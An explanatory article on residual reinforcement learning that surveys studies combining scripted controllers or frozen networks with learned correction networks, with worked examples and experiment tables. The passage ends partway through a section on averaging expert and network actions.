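# Combining hand-written expert policies with learned networks in reinforcement learning

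## What is combined, and the simplest way to combine it

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it toward behaviour that scores higher. For many of the tasks where people would like to use reinforcement learning, someone has already written a working program by hand. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) mentions routing heuristics in logistics, trading rules that are profitable but coarse, robot controllers that keep a machine stable but waste energy, and rule-based agents in video games. A hybrid policy combines such a program with a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the network and leaves the hand-written program unchanged.

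The hand-written half is the *scripted expert*. It may be a list of rules, a control law or a planner. Despite the name, some of the scripts in this literature fail more often than they succeed. The network is the *learned part*. Much of the recent work replaces the script with a network that has finished training and no longer changes. The term *base policy* covers both the script and this fixed network.

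### The reinforcement learning loop

At each time step the learner receives a *state* s, a description of the situation such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a block. It picks an *action* a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a number, the *reward* r. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*, and one run from start to finish is an *episode*. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to s′ after action a in state s. The states, actions, rewards, these probabilities and a discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a glossary of the terms control engineers use for the same loop: the environment is the plant, the agent is the controller, actions are written u,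 and costs replace rewards.

The learner's aim is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so a faster policy scores slightly higher. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy. A finer quantity, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

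`Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · Q(s′, policy(s′)) ]`

A network that estimates Q is called a *critic*. When actions are continuous, as motor commands are, a program can't evaluate every action to find the best one. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes the usual solution, in which a second network, the *actor*, proposes an action, and training shifts that action along the critic's gradient toward a higher estimated Q.

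Many of these methods keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′) from which training draws random batches. Learning from these stored transitions requires an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by another policy, such as the expert or an earlier version of the network. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from data the current policy has just collected, then discards it. This difference can decide which kind of algorithm is practical on a physical robot. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, used an off-policy algorithm to train a humanoid with five-fingered hands, and judged that an earlier on-policy method needed too much data to run outside simulation.

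Rewards can also be rare. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) uses a block-pushing task in which an episode lasts 50 steps and the reward is 1 when the block is within a small radius of the target and 0 otherwise. This is called a *sparse reward*. An untrained network that never touches the block receives only zeros, which give it no information about how to improve.

### What a scripted expert looks like

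The smallest useful example is the proportional controller. A cart stands at position x and should stand at `x*`. The controller commands a movement in proportion to the error:

`u = -k(x - x*)`

If each command moves the cart by exactly u, every step multiplies the error by (1 − k). A gain of k = 0.5 halves the error. At k = 1.5 the cart overshoots and swings from side to side before it settles, and above 2 the swings grow. Silver and colleagues made one of their flawed experts this way, raising the gains of a pick-and-place script until the gripper oscillated and about half the attempts failed.

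If a steady wind pushes the cart 0.1 m forward per step and k = 0.5, the cart comes to rest 0.2 m from its target, where the command to move 0.1 m back cancels the wind's push. The formula has no term to account for wind, though an engineer would know the textbook fix, which is to add a term that accumulates past error.

A script for a game bot looks different. The first rule whose condition holds decides the action:

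1. If health is below 30 and a health pack is in view, walk to the pack.
2. If an enemy is in view and the weapon is loaded, shoot.
3. If the weapon is empty, reload.
4. Otherwise, walk to the next waypoint on the patrol route.

The threshold of 30 is somebody's guess, and the bot's behaviour changes abruptly there, from shooting at 30 health to running at 29. The robot scripts of Silver and colleagues have the same form. Their pushing script does nothing if the block is at the target. Otherwise, it pushes if the block is between the gripper and the target, lowers the gripper if it is above the right spot behind the block, and in all other cases moves the gripper to above that spot. The script has two adjustable numbers, a distance threshold and a gain, and Silver and colleagues tuned the gain by hand for a block with a friction coefficient of 1.0. Another of their experts is a planner. At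 each step it searches ahead in a copy of the simulator, with the gripper restricted to six directions of movement, and takes the first action of the best sequence it finds.

Scripts like this can be reliable but far from optimal. *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (Rosenstein and Barto, 2002) uses one that steers a ship straight at its goal and ignores the water current. The ship always arrives, but it takes 1,111 seconds, compared with 536.6 for the best possible route.

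### Adding a correction

The simplest way to join the two halves is to add their outputs:

`action = expert(s) + f(s)`

The network f outputs the *residual*, a correction to whatever the script proposes. For the cart in the wind, the ideal residual is −0.1 m in every state. With that correction, the controller's own formula takes the error to zero. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on a robot arm, where the network learned to cancel a constant offset in the commands. Silver and colleagues point out that the residual is a small fix when the expert is nearly perfect, but that a bad expert's output is little more than a hint about where to explore. Most cases are somewhere between these two.

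Training changes the network's weights, θ, and needs to know how the action responds to them. The expert contains no θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero, and

`∇θ action = ∇θ f(s)`

In an actor-critic method, the full update multiplies the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action by the slope of f with respect to θ. The expert supplies only a number, which sets the point at which training evaluates the critic's slope, so nobody has to differentiate the script. It can jump at a threshold, call a search routine, or look up its answer in a table. One base policy used by Silver and colleagues stored 500 states with an action for each and returned the action of the nearest stored state. Such a table has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but the method still works on top of it.

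The expert must also be callable, meaning that it can produce an action for any state the hybrid policy reaches. Bolychev and colleagues distinguish this case from having only recordings of an expert, and they note that a residual policy still needs its expert after training ends. The actions must also be quantities that a program can add. Adding a small correction to "shoot" has no meaning, so the game bot needs a different way to combine the expert with the network.

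### The residual decision process

Addition also changes the problem that the learning algorithm has to solve. Suppose that in state s the network outputs f. The expert computes its own action from the same s, and the environment responds to the sum. The probability that f leads from s to s′ is therefore

`T_res(s, f, s′) = T(s, expert(s) + f, s′)`

As long as the expert is a fixed function of s, the right-hand side depends only on s and f, so the Markov property holds. The same states, with corrections in place of actions and T_res in place of T, therefore form a new decision process, which Silver and colleagues call the residual MDP. The expert is now part of the environment's dynamics, and any standard learning method can run on the residual MDP unmodified.

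In the residual problem, learning starts from the expert's performance. In the cart example, a network that outputs zero leaves the cart parked 0.2 m from its target, whereas in the original problem the same network lets the wind carry the cart away at 0.1 m per step.

The same substitution applies to the reward wherever it depends on the action. Silver and colleagues write the residual process with the reward function unchanged, which is harmless when the reward depends only on where the block is. But one of their six tasks also penalises large actions, and there the penalty should apply to the combined action. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as a function of the combined action.

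What the expert does not change is the ceiling. If f may take any value, then for every action a there is exactly one correction that produces it, f = a − expert(s), so the best return in the residual process equals the best return in the original one. A poor script costs nothing at the optimum and a good one adds nothing there. (Put a limit on f and this no longer holds in general.)

The condition that the expert be a function of s is easy to break by accident. Rule 4 of the game bot sends it to the *next* waypoint, so the script must store which one it visited last. If the state doesn't include this information, the same s and the same f can send the bot to different places, and the process the network trains on is no longer Markov. Adding the script's internal variables to the network's input fixes this.

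A base policy that draws its actions at random causes a related problem. The decision process is still well defined, since one can average over the draws, but the critic has to learn from data in which the same correction is added to different base actions. Dodeja and colleagues tested this on a simulated block-lifting task with two kinds of critic, one that scores the correction alone and one that scores the sum. Both worked when the base policy was a deterministic network, but only the critic of the sum worked when the network sampled its actions. Most scripts are deterministic, so this result suggests either critic should work with them, and the algorithm that Johannink and colleagues published for hand-made controllers stores only the correction in its replay buffer. Storing the sum is still safer, because a record that action a led from s to s′ stays true if somebody later edits the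 script, whereas a record of the correction f holds only for the version running at the time.

### From supervisors to frozen networks

The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. Rosenstein and Barto credit two earlier pairs of researchers, Clouse and Utgoff, and Benbrahim and Franklin, with the first combinations of a supervisor and an actor-critic learner. In their own design both halves propose a complete action and the environment receives a weighted average:

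`action = w · expert(s) + (1 - w) · learner(s)`

They write k for the learner's share, 1 − w. The expert weight w starts at 1 and falls in the states that the system visits often, so the learner takes over region by region. While w is high, the learner also learns to imitate the supervisor. In 2004, Rosenstein and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller* moved the scheme to a real seven-jointed arm, which after 120 trials used about 20% less effort than under the hand-made controller alone. With averaging, the network has to produce a whole action as the script fades out, whereas the additive form keeps the script and has the network produce only a correction to its action. The additive form reached robotics in December 2018, in independent papers by Johannink and colleagues and by Silver and colleagues, both of which reported hybrids that beat their scripts.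 Johannink and colleagues' controller received only the robot's own state and steered the gripper into place, while their network also received the positions of the blocks it had to avoid knocking over. Both papers also tried base controllers that were not purely scripts. One of Silver's planned with a learned model of the environment, and one of Johannink's was a policy trained in simulation.

Since then the base has more often been a network trained to imitate human demonstrations (behaviour cloning). Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, trace this line through several systems and add their own, in which a person steps in to correct the robot during training. The practical reason for the shift, according to Ankile and colleagues, is that modern cloned policies are hard to train directly with reinforcement learning. These policies have up to billions of parameters and often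 produce actions in chunks of several steps or by gradually removing noise from a random sample (a diffusion policy). Adding a small residual network avoids the problem by treating the large one as a black box. Recently, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) added a residual to a frozen diffusion policy, and *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) added one to the general-purpose robot model π0.5. Engineered bases are still used. For robot locomotion, *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned layer to a model-predictive controller, a planner that re-solves its problem at every step.

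Much of the newest evidence therefore comes from bases that nobody wrote by hand. Findings about the gradient, the residual process, and the damage a badly trained critic can do also apply to scripts, because they follow from the base being fixed and opaque. Other findings need more care, because cloned policies and scripts fail in different ways and may need quite different corrections. Cloned policies tend to fail in states that their demonstrations covered thinly, where small errors compound, as Iavorskaia and colleagues describe. A script fails where its author's assumptions are false, and it may fail the same way every time. For example, the pushing script tuned for a friction of 1.0 pushes the block too hard when the friction is 0.18.

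Some methods also depend on things that a script lacks. Dodeja and colleagues apply the residual only where the base is uncertain, which they measure by distance from its training data or by disagreement among several trained copies. A rule list has neither training data nor trained copies. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, the residual network takes the frozen model's internal representation of the scene as its input, and a proportional controller has no such representation. Chunking also makes it harder to compare learned bases with scripts. A cloned policy that commits to eight actions at a time, as in *Beyond Validation Loss*, cannot respond to new observations until the chunk ends. A residual that acts at every step, as in the system of Ankile and colleagues, restores the missing feedback. Some of the gain over such a base may come from that feedback alone,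 and a script that already reacts at every step would not get that part of the gain.

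## Why an expert can speed up training, and which experts do

If the correction has no limit, a script affects how long the network takes to reach the hybrid's best possible return, but not what that return is. It can shorten training in three ways: training starts from behaviour that already works some of the time, the network receives rewards early, and the correction may be easier to learn than the whole task. An expert can provide any one of these benefits without the other two, so a mediocre script may help far more on one task than a good script does on another.

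### A better start, early rewards and an easier remainder

The hybrid starts with the script's full performance only if the network adds nothing at first. Silver and colleagues ensure this by setting the network's last layer to zero, so that f(s) = 0 in every state. This matters on a physical machine, because an untrained network on its own moves the arm more or less at random. However, starting at 50% success by itself saves only the training steps that a network without a script would need to reach 50%.

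When rewards are rare, those steps can be nearly all of them. Suppose a task takes 20 choices in a row, each among 4 actions, and only one sequence earns the reward. Random play finds it with probability

`(1/4)^20 ≈ 9 × 10^-13`

or about 9 in 10^13. On average the first reward comes after 1.1 trillion episodes, and a simulator that runs a thousand episodes per second would need 35 years to get through them. An expert that succeeds in 15% of its episodes finds a reward after 1/0.15, or about 7, episodes. It has a 96% chance of at least one success in the first 20.

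The example is extreme because only one sequence works. If a million of the 1.1 trillion sequences earned the reward, random play would need about 1.1 million episodes, and the same simulator would finish them in under 20 minutes. An expert's early rewards add almost nothing when random play already succeeds often. Pitkin's *Mini-spire* describes a small C++ engine for the fights in Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck and battles monsters. Random play wins 52% of the easy fights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm, reached about 90% within 50,000 steps, and the engine runs about 145,000 steps per second, so training on these fights doesn't need an expert.

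For the cart in the wind, a network trained from scratch has to learn the complete control law, −0.5(x − x\*) − 0.1. A network added to the script has to learn only the constant −0.1. The residual is nearly as simple when the script's gain is too high. If the script commands −1.5 times the error where −1 times the error would be ideal, the network has to learn +0.5(x − x\*), which is linear in the error.

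Other scripts leave the network a correction that is harder to learn than the original task. A rule-based script changes its action abruptly at a threshold. If the best action changes smoothly there, the network has to cancel the script's jump with an equal and opposite jump at exactly the same place, and networks fit smooth functions more easily than jumps. Silver and colleagues concede that they could not tell in advance which kind of script they had. Their pick-and-place script oscillated and needed only a change of gain to work well. The correction turned out to be easy for a network to learn, but the simplicity of the fix did not guarantee this.

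### Six simulated tasks

Silver and colleagues ran their experiments in 2018 with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm, combined with *hindsight experience replay*. This technique relabels stored transitions as if the place where the block ended up had been the goal all along, so that failed episodes also contain some rewards. Each result is an average over five random seeds, and the percentages below are approximate success rates.

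| Task | Base policy and its flaw | Base alone | Hybrid | Same algorithm from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Planner with a short search and six directions of movement | 50% | 100% | Nearly 100%, but about ten times the data to reach 90% |
| Push a slippery block | Script tuned for higher friction | 45% | 100% | 100%, more slowly |
| Pick and place | Script with its gains set too high | 50% | 100% after about 1 million steps | 100%, with nearly ten times the data |
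| Drag a block with a hook, noisy readings | Script that is nearly perfect without noise | 15% | 80% | Fails |
| Drag odd objects past obstacles with a hook | The same script | 55% | Just under 80% | Only occasional lucky successes |
| Push a cylinder with a seven-jointed arm | Stored actions of a planner with a learned model | Scored by reward | Better than the stored actions and the full planner | Same final level, more slowly |

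In both pushing tasks and in pick-and-place, the expert reduced the amount of data needed, but the network would have reached the same performance without it. On the two hook tasks, the network made no progress without an expert. In the obstacle task, its gripper never touched the hook. Hindsight relabelling helps little here, because if the block never moves, the only goal it can be relabelled as reaching is its starting position. These failures are for one algorithm from 2018 with a sparse reward, and a newer algorithm or a much longer run might succeed.

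The two hook tasks also differ in the information the network receives. In the noisy task, the measured positions and rotations of the block and the hook contain random errors. The network averages features from two successive readings, while the script uses only the current one, so part of the rise from 15% to 80% may come from the second reading. In the obstacle task, the script must handle 100 objects, including bowls, teddy bears and small chairs, and boxes fixed to the table at random. Neither the script nor the network receives information about the shapes or the boxes. The network still gained more than 20 points, apparently by finding a movement that suits most objects. In one example, it seemed to lift the hook over obstacles and reach around in a wider arc than the script did.

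### Using the expert only to explore

Silver and colleagues built a control condition, *Expert Explore*, to find out how much of the gain comes from early rewards. At each step, with their chosen settings, the script acts with probability 0.48, the network acts with probability 0.40, and a random action is taken with probability 0.12. The network can learn from successes that the script happens to reach, but it must output complete actions itself, so it neither starts at the script's level of performance nor has the simpler job of correcting the script.

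On the plain pushing task, Expert Explore learned faster than the network alone and the hybrid was only slightly faster than Expert Explore, so most of the speedup came from better exploration. On pick-and-place, the hybrid had a clearer lead over Expert Explore. On the obstacle task, Expert Explore ended slightly above the script's 55% but well below the hybrid.

The noisy hook task separates the causes best. The hybrid quickly reached 80%, while Expert Explore showed its first real successes only after 5 million simulator steps, although both used the same script, network architecture and algorithm. If the script only led the learner to rewards, both should have improved. A head start of 15% also can't explain a final rate of 80% by itself. Silver and colleagues therefore suspect that the residual problem was easier than the original one. To solve the original problem, the network has to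 learn to find the hook, grasp it, carry it behind the block and pull. The script already attempts all of that, so the residual network only has to make the attempt less sensitive to noise.

This argument has a weakness, because Expert Explore mixes its sources step by step and the script rarely stays in control. The chance that the script acts ten times in a row is 0.48^10, or about 0.06%, and an episode in this task lasts 100 steps. A gripper that must hold a hook while half of its commands come from elsewhere probably succeeds far less than 15% of the time. Silver and colleagues attribute the failure to how often the script drops the hook. A cleaner control would let the script play whole episodes, so that 15% of those in the replay buffer ended in a reward. The result does show that the early rewards obtained with step-by-step mixing were not enough, and that the hybrid had some other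 advantage. It is unknown how much of the gap the mixing explains.

### Two studies on real robots

Johannink and colleagues trained a robot arm to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without knocking them over. With the standing blocks placed straight, the hand-made controller and the hybrid each succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. The researchers then randomly turned each standing block 20 degrees one way or the other, or left it straight. The controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the hybrid in 15 of 20, after about 8,000 training samples, or three hours on the robot. With only 20 trials, the true success rates are uncertain, roughly 53% to 89% for the hybrid and 3% to 30% for the controller, but the two ranges do not overlap. The network had learned to nudge the blocks into position during the descent.

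A network without the controller learned more slowly and ended with lower performance. Early rewards cannot explain this difference, because the reward was not sparse. It measured the distance to the goal and the tilt of the blocks at every step. The controller must have helped by providing a better start, leaving less difficult behavior to learn, or both. Another test fixed the side blocks in place and used a policy that had learned the insertion in simulation as the base. The residual added to this policy solved the real task in under 1,000 steps.

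The following year, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, applied the method to electrical plugs. Their script is a proportional controller that starts 5 cm above the socket and reaches it in about ten steps. The network takes a 32 × 32 grey image as input, and its reward is based on the pixel-by-pixel difference from a picture of the inserted plug. They compared two off-policy algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), which adjusts the randomness of its actions as it learns, and TD3, which adds noise of a fixed size. They also tested recorded human demonstrations in place of the controller. The table gives success rates over 25 attempts, first with the socket at the controller's target position and then with that target off by 1 mm.

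| Plug | Controller alone | Network alone (SAC) | Network with demonstrations (TD3) | Hybrid (SAC) | Hybrid (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 100% / 60% | 36% / 32% | 88% / 60% | 100% / 80% | 0% / 0% |
| D-Sub | 100% / 44% | 0% / 0% | 52% / 52% | 100% / 64% | 52% / 52% |
| Model-E | 52% / 24% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 20% | 100% / 76% | 0% / 0% |

(For the hybrid on the Model-E plug with the 1 mm error, their text gives 16 successes out of 25, which is 64% and not 76%. Either figure is far above the controller's 24%.)

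The network alone sometimes exploited the reward by lowering the plug in front of the socket or behind it, where the picture looks almost right. In the hybrid, the controller keeps pulling the plug sideways toward the socket. This makes the false solution much harder to reach and leaves the network to handle mainly the last millimetres.

The last column shows that training with TD3 could make the hybrid worse than the controller it started from. The hybrid failed every time on the USB plug, which the controller alone inserted every time when the position was exact. Schoettler and colleagues observed that TD3 pushed the network's output toward the largest allowed values, while SAC acted more moderately. The demonstration condition also used TD3, so the table makes demonstrations look worse than they are. Compared with the TD3 hybrid, demonstrations did better on two plugs and equally well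 on the third. On these tasks, the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the choice between a controller and demonstrations.

### Auditing an expert before building on it

A few hundred episodes of the script on its own can settle much of the question before anyone writes training code.

An audit of the expert starts with its success rate, measured over enough episodes to give a useful estimate. Three successes in 20 episodes are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 36%, while 15 in 100 narrow the range to between 9% and 23%. If the expert always succeeds, as the block-insertion controller did when the standing blocks were straight, a network can't improve the success rate. The case for a network then rests on speed, effort or harder conditions, and the audit should measure those.

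A second run of the test should add exploration noise to the script's actions, since the hybrid will explore from its first episode. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the noise has a 10% chance at each step of causing an unrecoverable failure. A script that never fails without noise then succeeds in 0.9^20, or about 12%, of its episodes. The success rate with noise is the one that predicts how often the hybrid will find rewards early in training.

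No study gives a minimum success rate for scripts, and the closest evidence comes from frozen learned policies. In *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling*, Gong, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained residuals for a simulated lamp-assembly task on two versions of the same base network, one trained for 100 steps and the other for 3,000. The residual on the better base learned faster and performed better by the end, but a poor base was often good enough. Their method, which also gives the residual network a prediction of the next state, raised the success rate on round-table assembly from 5.8% to 96.8%. On lamp assembly, it raised a base's success rate from 1.5% to 74.5%, while an ordinary residual raised it to 51.7%. But a base that attached a table leg in 4.4% of attempts, from widely varied starting positions, reached only 44.0%.

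The initial success rate does not predict the final one across tasks. Part of the gain may also come from reacting at every step, whereas these bases commit to eight actions at a time. Gong and colleagues report that such training often takes hundreds of millions of interactions. A base that succeeds 1.5% of the time produces a reward about every 68 episodes. That is tolerable in a fast simulator, but a real robot that needs a minute per attempt would take more than an hour per success.

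#### How it fails and where it goes

The kind of failure matters more than the failure rate. Watching the failed episodes one by one helps identify what change to the actions would have made each one succeed. An additive residual works well if the script has a constant offset, uses a wrong gain or pushes slightly too hard, because the correction needed is small. If the script fails because it lacks information, the network needs that information as an input, like the block positions in the experiment of Johannink and colleagues. The most difficult case is a script with the wrong plan, such as one that approaches a block from the wrong side. The network then has to override the script for many consecutive steps before it receives any reward, and random exploration around the script's actions is unlikely to produce such a sequence.

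Silver and colleagues did this kind of sorting for their pushing planner and found several faults. Its search considered only ten positions per step and sometimes missed a good sequence. The gripper could move in only six directions, so it took detours and ran out of time. The rule of thumb guiding the search was occasionally misleading. Most failures occurred when the gripper had to move to the other side of the block. A network that can add diagonal movement plausibly fixes the detours, but the other faults need a better route.

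The states that the script reaches determine what the network can practise. If most episodes end early, the replay buffer holds almost nothing from the later stages. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, measured this imbalance in a card game. Their agent has no scripted expert, but the problem is the same. In an early version, the boss fight at the end of the third act made up 7% of the decisions and 59% of the losses. To correct this, they started half of the training episodes from saved intermediate states, chosen more often from the parts of the game where full runs failed. Compared with spreading the restarts evenly, this weighting raised one character's win rate by 3.6 percentage points on average and made no consistent difference for another. For an audit, it is enough to record how far each episode gets and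 what share of all steps falls in the stage where failures happen. If that share is tiny and the simulator can save and restore states, restarts are an option for a hybrid as well.

#### What it costs to ask, and what it remembers

Training calls the expert at every step, so the expert's running time adds up. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) timed several kinds of game-playing policy. A short Python program chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, so a million calls would take about 11 seconds. A planner that searches in a learned model of the game took 46 milliseconds per action (about 13 hours for a million calls), and a language model that picks every move took 1.29 seconds (about 15 days). Silver and colleagues found the planner for their last task too slow to use, so they replaced it with a table of stored actions, which was a hundred to a thousand times faster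 and only slightly worse.

Off-policy training can multiply the number of calls to the expert, which is easy to overlook. The critic's target uses the policy's action in the next state, and in a hybrid that action includes the expert's. A program that recomputes the expert's action for every training batch of 256 transitions makes 256 extra calls per update. A deterministic expert that never changes always chooses the same action in a given state, so the replay buffer can store its actions for each transition's current and next states.

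The last check is for hidden variables, such as the game bot's last waypoint, timers, counters and "current phase" variables. The network must receive these as inputs. A simple test is to save some observations, call the script on each at different moments in an episode and again after a reset, and compare the outputs. If the outputs for the same observation differ, the script has memory, reads a clock or draws random numbers.

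Some controllers written by language models use clocks or random numbers. The programs that Ahmed and colleagues generated for simulated walking robots receive the time step as well as the observation, so they can use terms such as sin(ωt) to keep a rhythm. A residual network on top of such a gait needs the elapsed time, or the sine and cosine, among its inputs. In Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, the program for a four-legged robot adds a little random noise to all twelve of its commands. Deleting the line that adds the noise would be the simplest way to use this program as a base policy. In parallel training, every copy of the environment needs its own copy of the program's variables, or the timers of different episodes will get mixed up.

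### Repairing the script or writing a new one

The audit sometimes leads to a simpler solution than a hybrid. Lowering the gains would have fixed Silver and colleagues' pick-and-place script. The slippery block also calls for a new gain, and a term that accumulates past error would remove the constant offset in one of Johannink and colleagues' tests. The experiments on these tasks show that a network can find the correction, but a person could have found it in an afternoon. For tasks like the hook task with obstacles, however, Silver and colleagues say it is unclear where a person would even begin.

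When a script has the right structure but the wrong numbers, a search program can tune the numbers. Bosio and colleagues have a language model write the structure too. A code model with 7 billion parameters proposes control programs, and software replaces every number in them with an adjustable parameter. A simple evolutionary search then tunes each program's parameters for 100 iterations. The best programs go into the next prompt as examples to improve on. Compared with a search in which the language model also guessed the numbers, the score rose from 533 to 591 on swinging up a pendulum, from 159 to 252 on a simulated two-legged runner, and from 34 to 153 on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Each search took 2 to 10 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

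The resulting programs have fewer than 35 lines, and people can read and edit them. They can still contain unnecessary code. For example, the program for catching a ball in a cup tests whether an absolute value is greater than −12.071, which is always true. A reviewer should remove that line and look for others that do nothing.

Ahmed and colleagues let the language model see how its program played and revise it after each episode. In the video game Pong, one version steered the paddle toward the ball's current height, so the paddle arrived late and the program lost with a score of −8. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later and halved the tolerance around it. The revised program scored +18 in the next episode. Finding this program took 7 calls to the language model and about 25,000 steps in the game.

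After 100,000 training steps, PPO scored lower than the written programs on all six Atari games in the comparison. After 20 million steps, it scored higher on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still lower on the other three. Ahmed and colleagues' scoring favors the programs because it uses the best single episode in each run, and a program's average could be lower. The language model's revisions are also unreliable. Of 360 episodes, 72% scored below the best program found so far in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the episode just before. Anyone who uses this method has to keep the best version, because the latest one may be worse.

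Ahmed and colleagues tested tuning on the game Flappy Bird by changing the game's physics. When they ran their programs unaltered, the bird crashed before the end of the test in five combinations of program and change. Refitting the programs' numbers but not their structure restored full performance in three of the five and improved it in the other two. Refitting was not enough when gravity pointed upwards, because that requires different logic. A residual network might do better there because it is not confined to the program's formulas, but it would have to learn nearly the opposite of what the program does.

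Neither of these studies puts a trained network on top of the generated program. This is an obvious combination to try because it would provide a fast, readable base policy that needs little compute on tasks where nobody has written one. It also makes sense to tune the program's numbers as far as possible before adding a network, because any remaining failures are then more likely to require behavior that its formulas cannot express.

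### Training without an expert

With a fast simulator, the most direct alternative is to train without a script. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) trained networks to play Slay the Spire 2 with PPO and no human games, running the game's own code without graphics. A full run takes several hundred decisions, and chance plays a large part in it. At the highest difficulty the networks won between 62% and 77% of their runs, depending on the character, while human players of all levels who upload their games win 11% to 20%. Intermediate rewards for beating bosses and practice fights from saved states helped make the task learnable without an expert, although by the standard of the 20-choice example it should need one.

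Training took 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character. Johannink and colleagues' robot collected 8,000 samples in three hours, and at that rate 1.3 billion would take about 56 years. A slow simulator, unlike a real robot, can sometimes be rewritten to run much faster. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a 10,000-fold speed-up of a strategy game, and an agent that trained on the faster version for 260 billion time steps and reached first place on the game's public ranking.

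A simulator that needs little compute is not enough either. Chen and Xie also trained with PPO in the game's own code, for 1 to 1.8 billion decisions per character, and their networks won 8% of games at the same difficulty. The two projects used different versions of the game and tested on different runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the design of the network and its training matters as much as the number of steps.

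A network trained without an expert policy can still use human knowledge of the task. In AlphaDefect, the game engine calculates each card's damage after all modifiers and the health the player would lose by ending the turn now, and gives these results to the network. When Chen and colleagues removed these inputs for one character, the win rate fell by 8.3 points. When they removed the identities of the cards, relics and enemies, the network never won. A person who knows the rules well enough to write a script can put some of the same knowledge into the network's inputs without giving it a starting behaviour that it might later have to unlearn.

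A script is still useful for evaluating trained agents. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) wrote a rule-based player for the card game Gin Rummy and used it only to evaluate their reinforcement learning agents, never to train them. The agents beat a random opponent in more than 99% of games, but the rule-based player beat every one of them in 70% to 99% of games.

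## Joining the expert and the network when actions are continuous

The plain sum from the first section lets the network add anything to the expert's action. The combined policy can therefore still achieve the best possible return, but a half-trained network can also ruin a behaviour that worked. The other methods differ in how far the network can move the action and in what they require of the expert.

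### The bounded sum

The smallest change to the plain sum is a limit on the correction:

`action = expert(s) + b · tanh(f(s))`

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the network can change each coordinate of the action by at most b, the residual bound. Programmers usually rescale every action coordinate to run from −1 to 1, so with b = 0.1 the network can shift each coordinate by up to a twentieth of its full range in either direction.

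*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) tested the bounded sum on eight simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards. The base policies were frozen networks, either diffusion policies or Behavior Transformers, which pick a typical demonstrated action and add an offset to it. On their own, the Behavior Transformers succeeded in 15% to 78% of episodes, depending on the task. With a bounded correction phased in on a schedule, the hybrids succeeded in close to 100% of episodes on every task. The plain sum improved the diffusion policies on only three of six tasks and did badly with the Behavior Transformers. Yuan and colleagues argue that, because these tasks demand precision, random corrections of any appreciable size made the robot fail so often that it received no rewards.

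The right b varies a great deal. Yuan and colleagues used 0.03 for stacking cubes and 0.3 for inserting a peg with a Behavior Transformer underneath, but 0.1 for the same peg with a diffusion policy underneath. Setting b too small could lower the final success rate, and setting it too large slowed learning, though on a chair-pushing task anything from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually gave similar results. They start from the typical size of the actions in the demonstrations and adjust from there. A script has no demonstrations, but the audit gives a better figure, which is the size of the change that would have rescued the failed episodes. For the cart in the wind, b must be at least 0.1 m.

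The main argument for this design is that it requires little trust in the network. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a small learned correction to a handwritten engine controller, such as a look-up table or a set of rules, so that exploration stays near settings that already work. *Elastra* (2026) does the same for simulated humanoids, with frozen trained controllers as the base. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses Yuan and colleagues' bounds without their schedule, and protects the base policy by starting the last layer near zero.

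The weakness is that b is the same in every state. A script may need a correction of 0.02 nearly everywhere and a completely different action in the few states where its plan is wrong. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* raises this objection for policies cloned from few demonstrations, because their actions can be far from good ones. Its network outputs the executed action directly instead of a correction. With a script, a designer could also set a larger b by hand for the phase where it fails.

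### Averaging the two actions

Rosenstein and Barto's weighted average, in which w is the expert's share, can also be written as a sum:

`action = expert(s) + (1 - w) · (network(s) - expert(s))`

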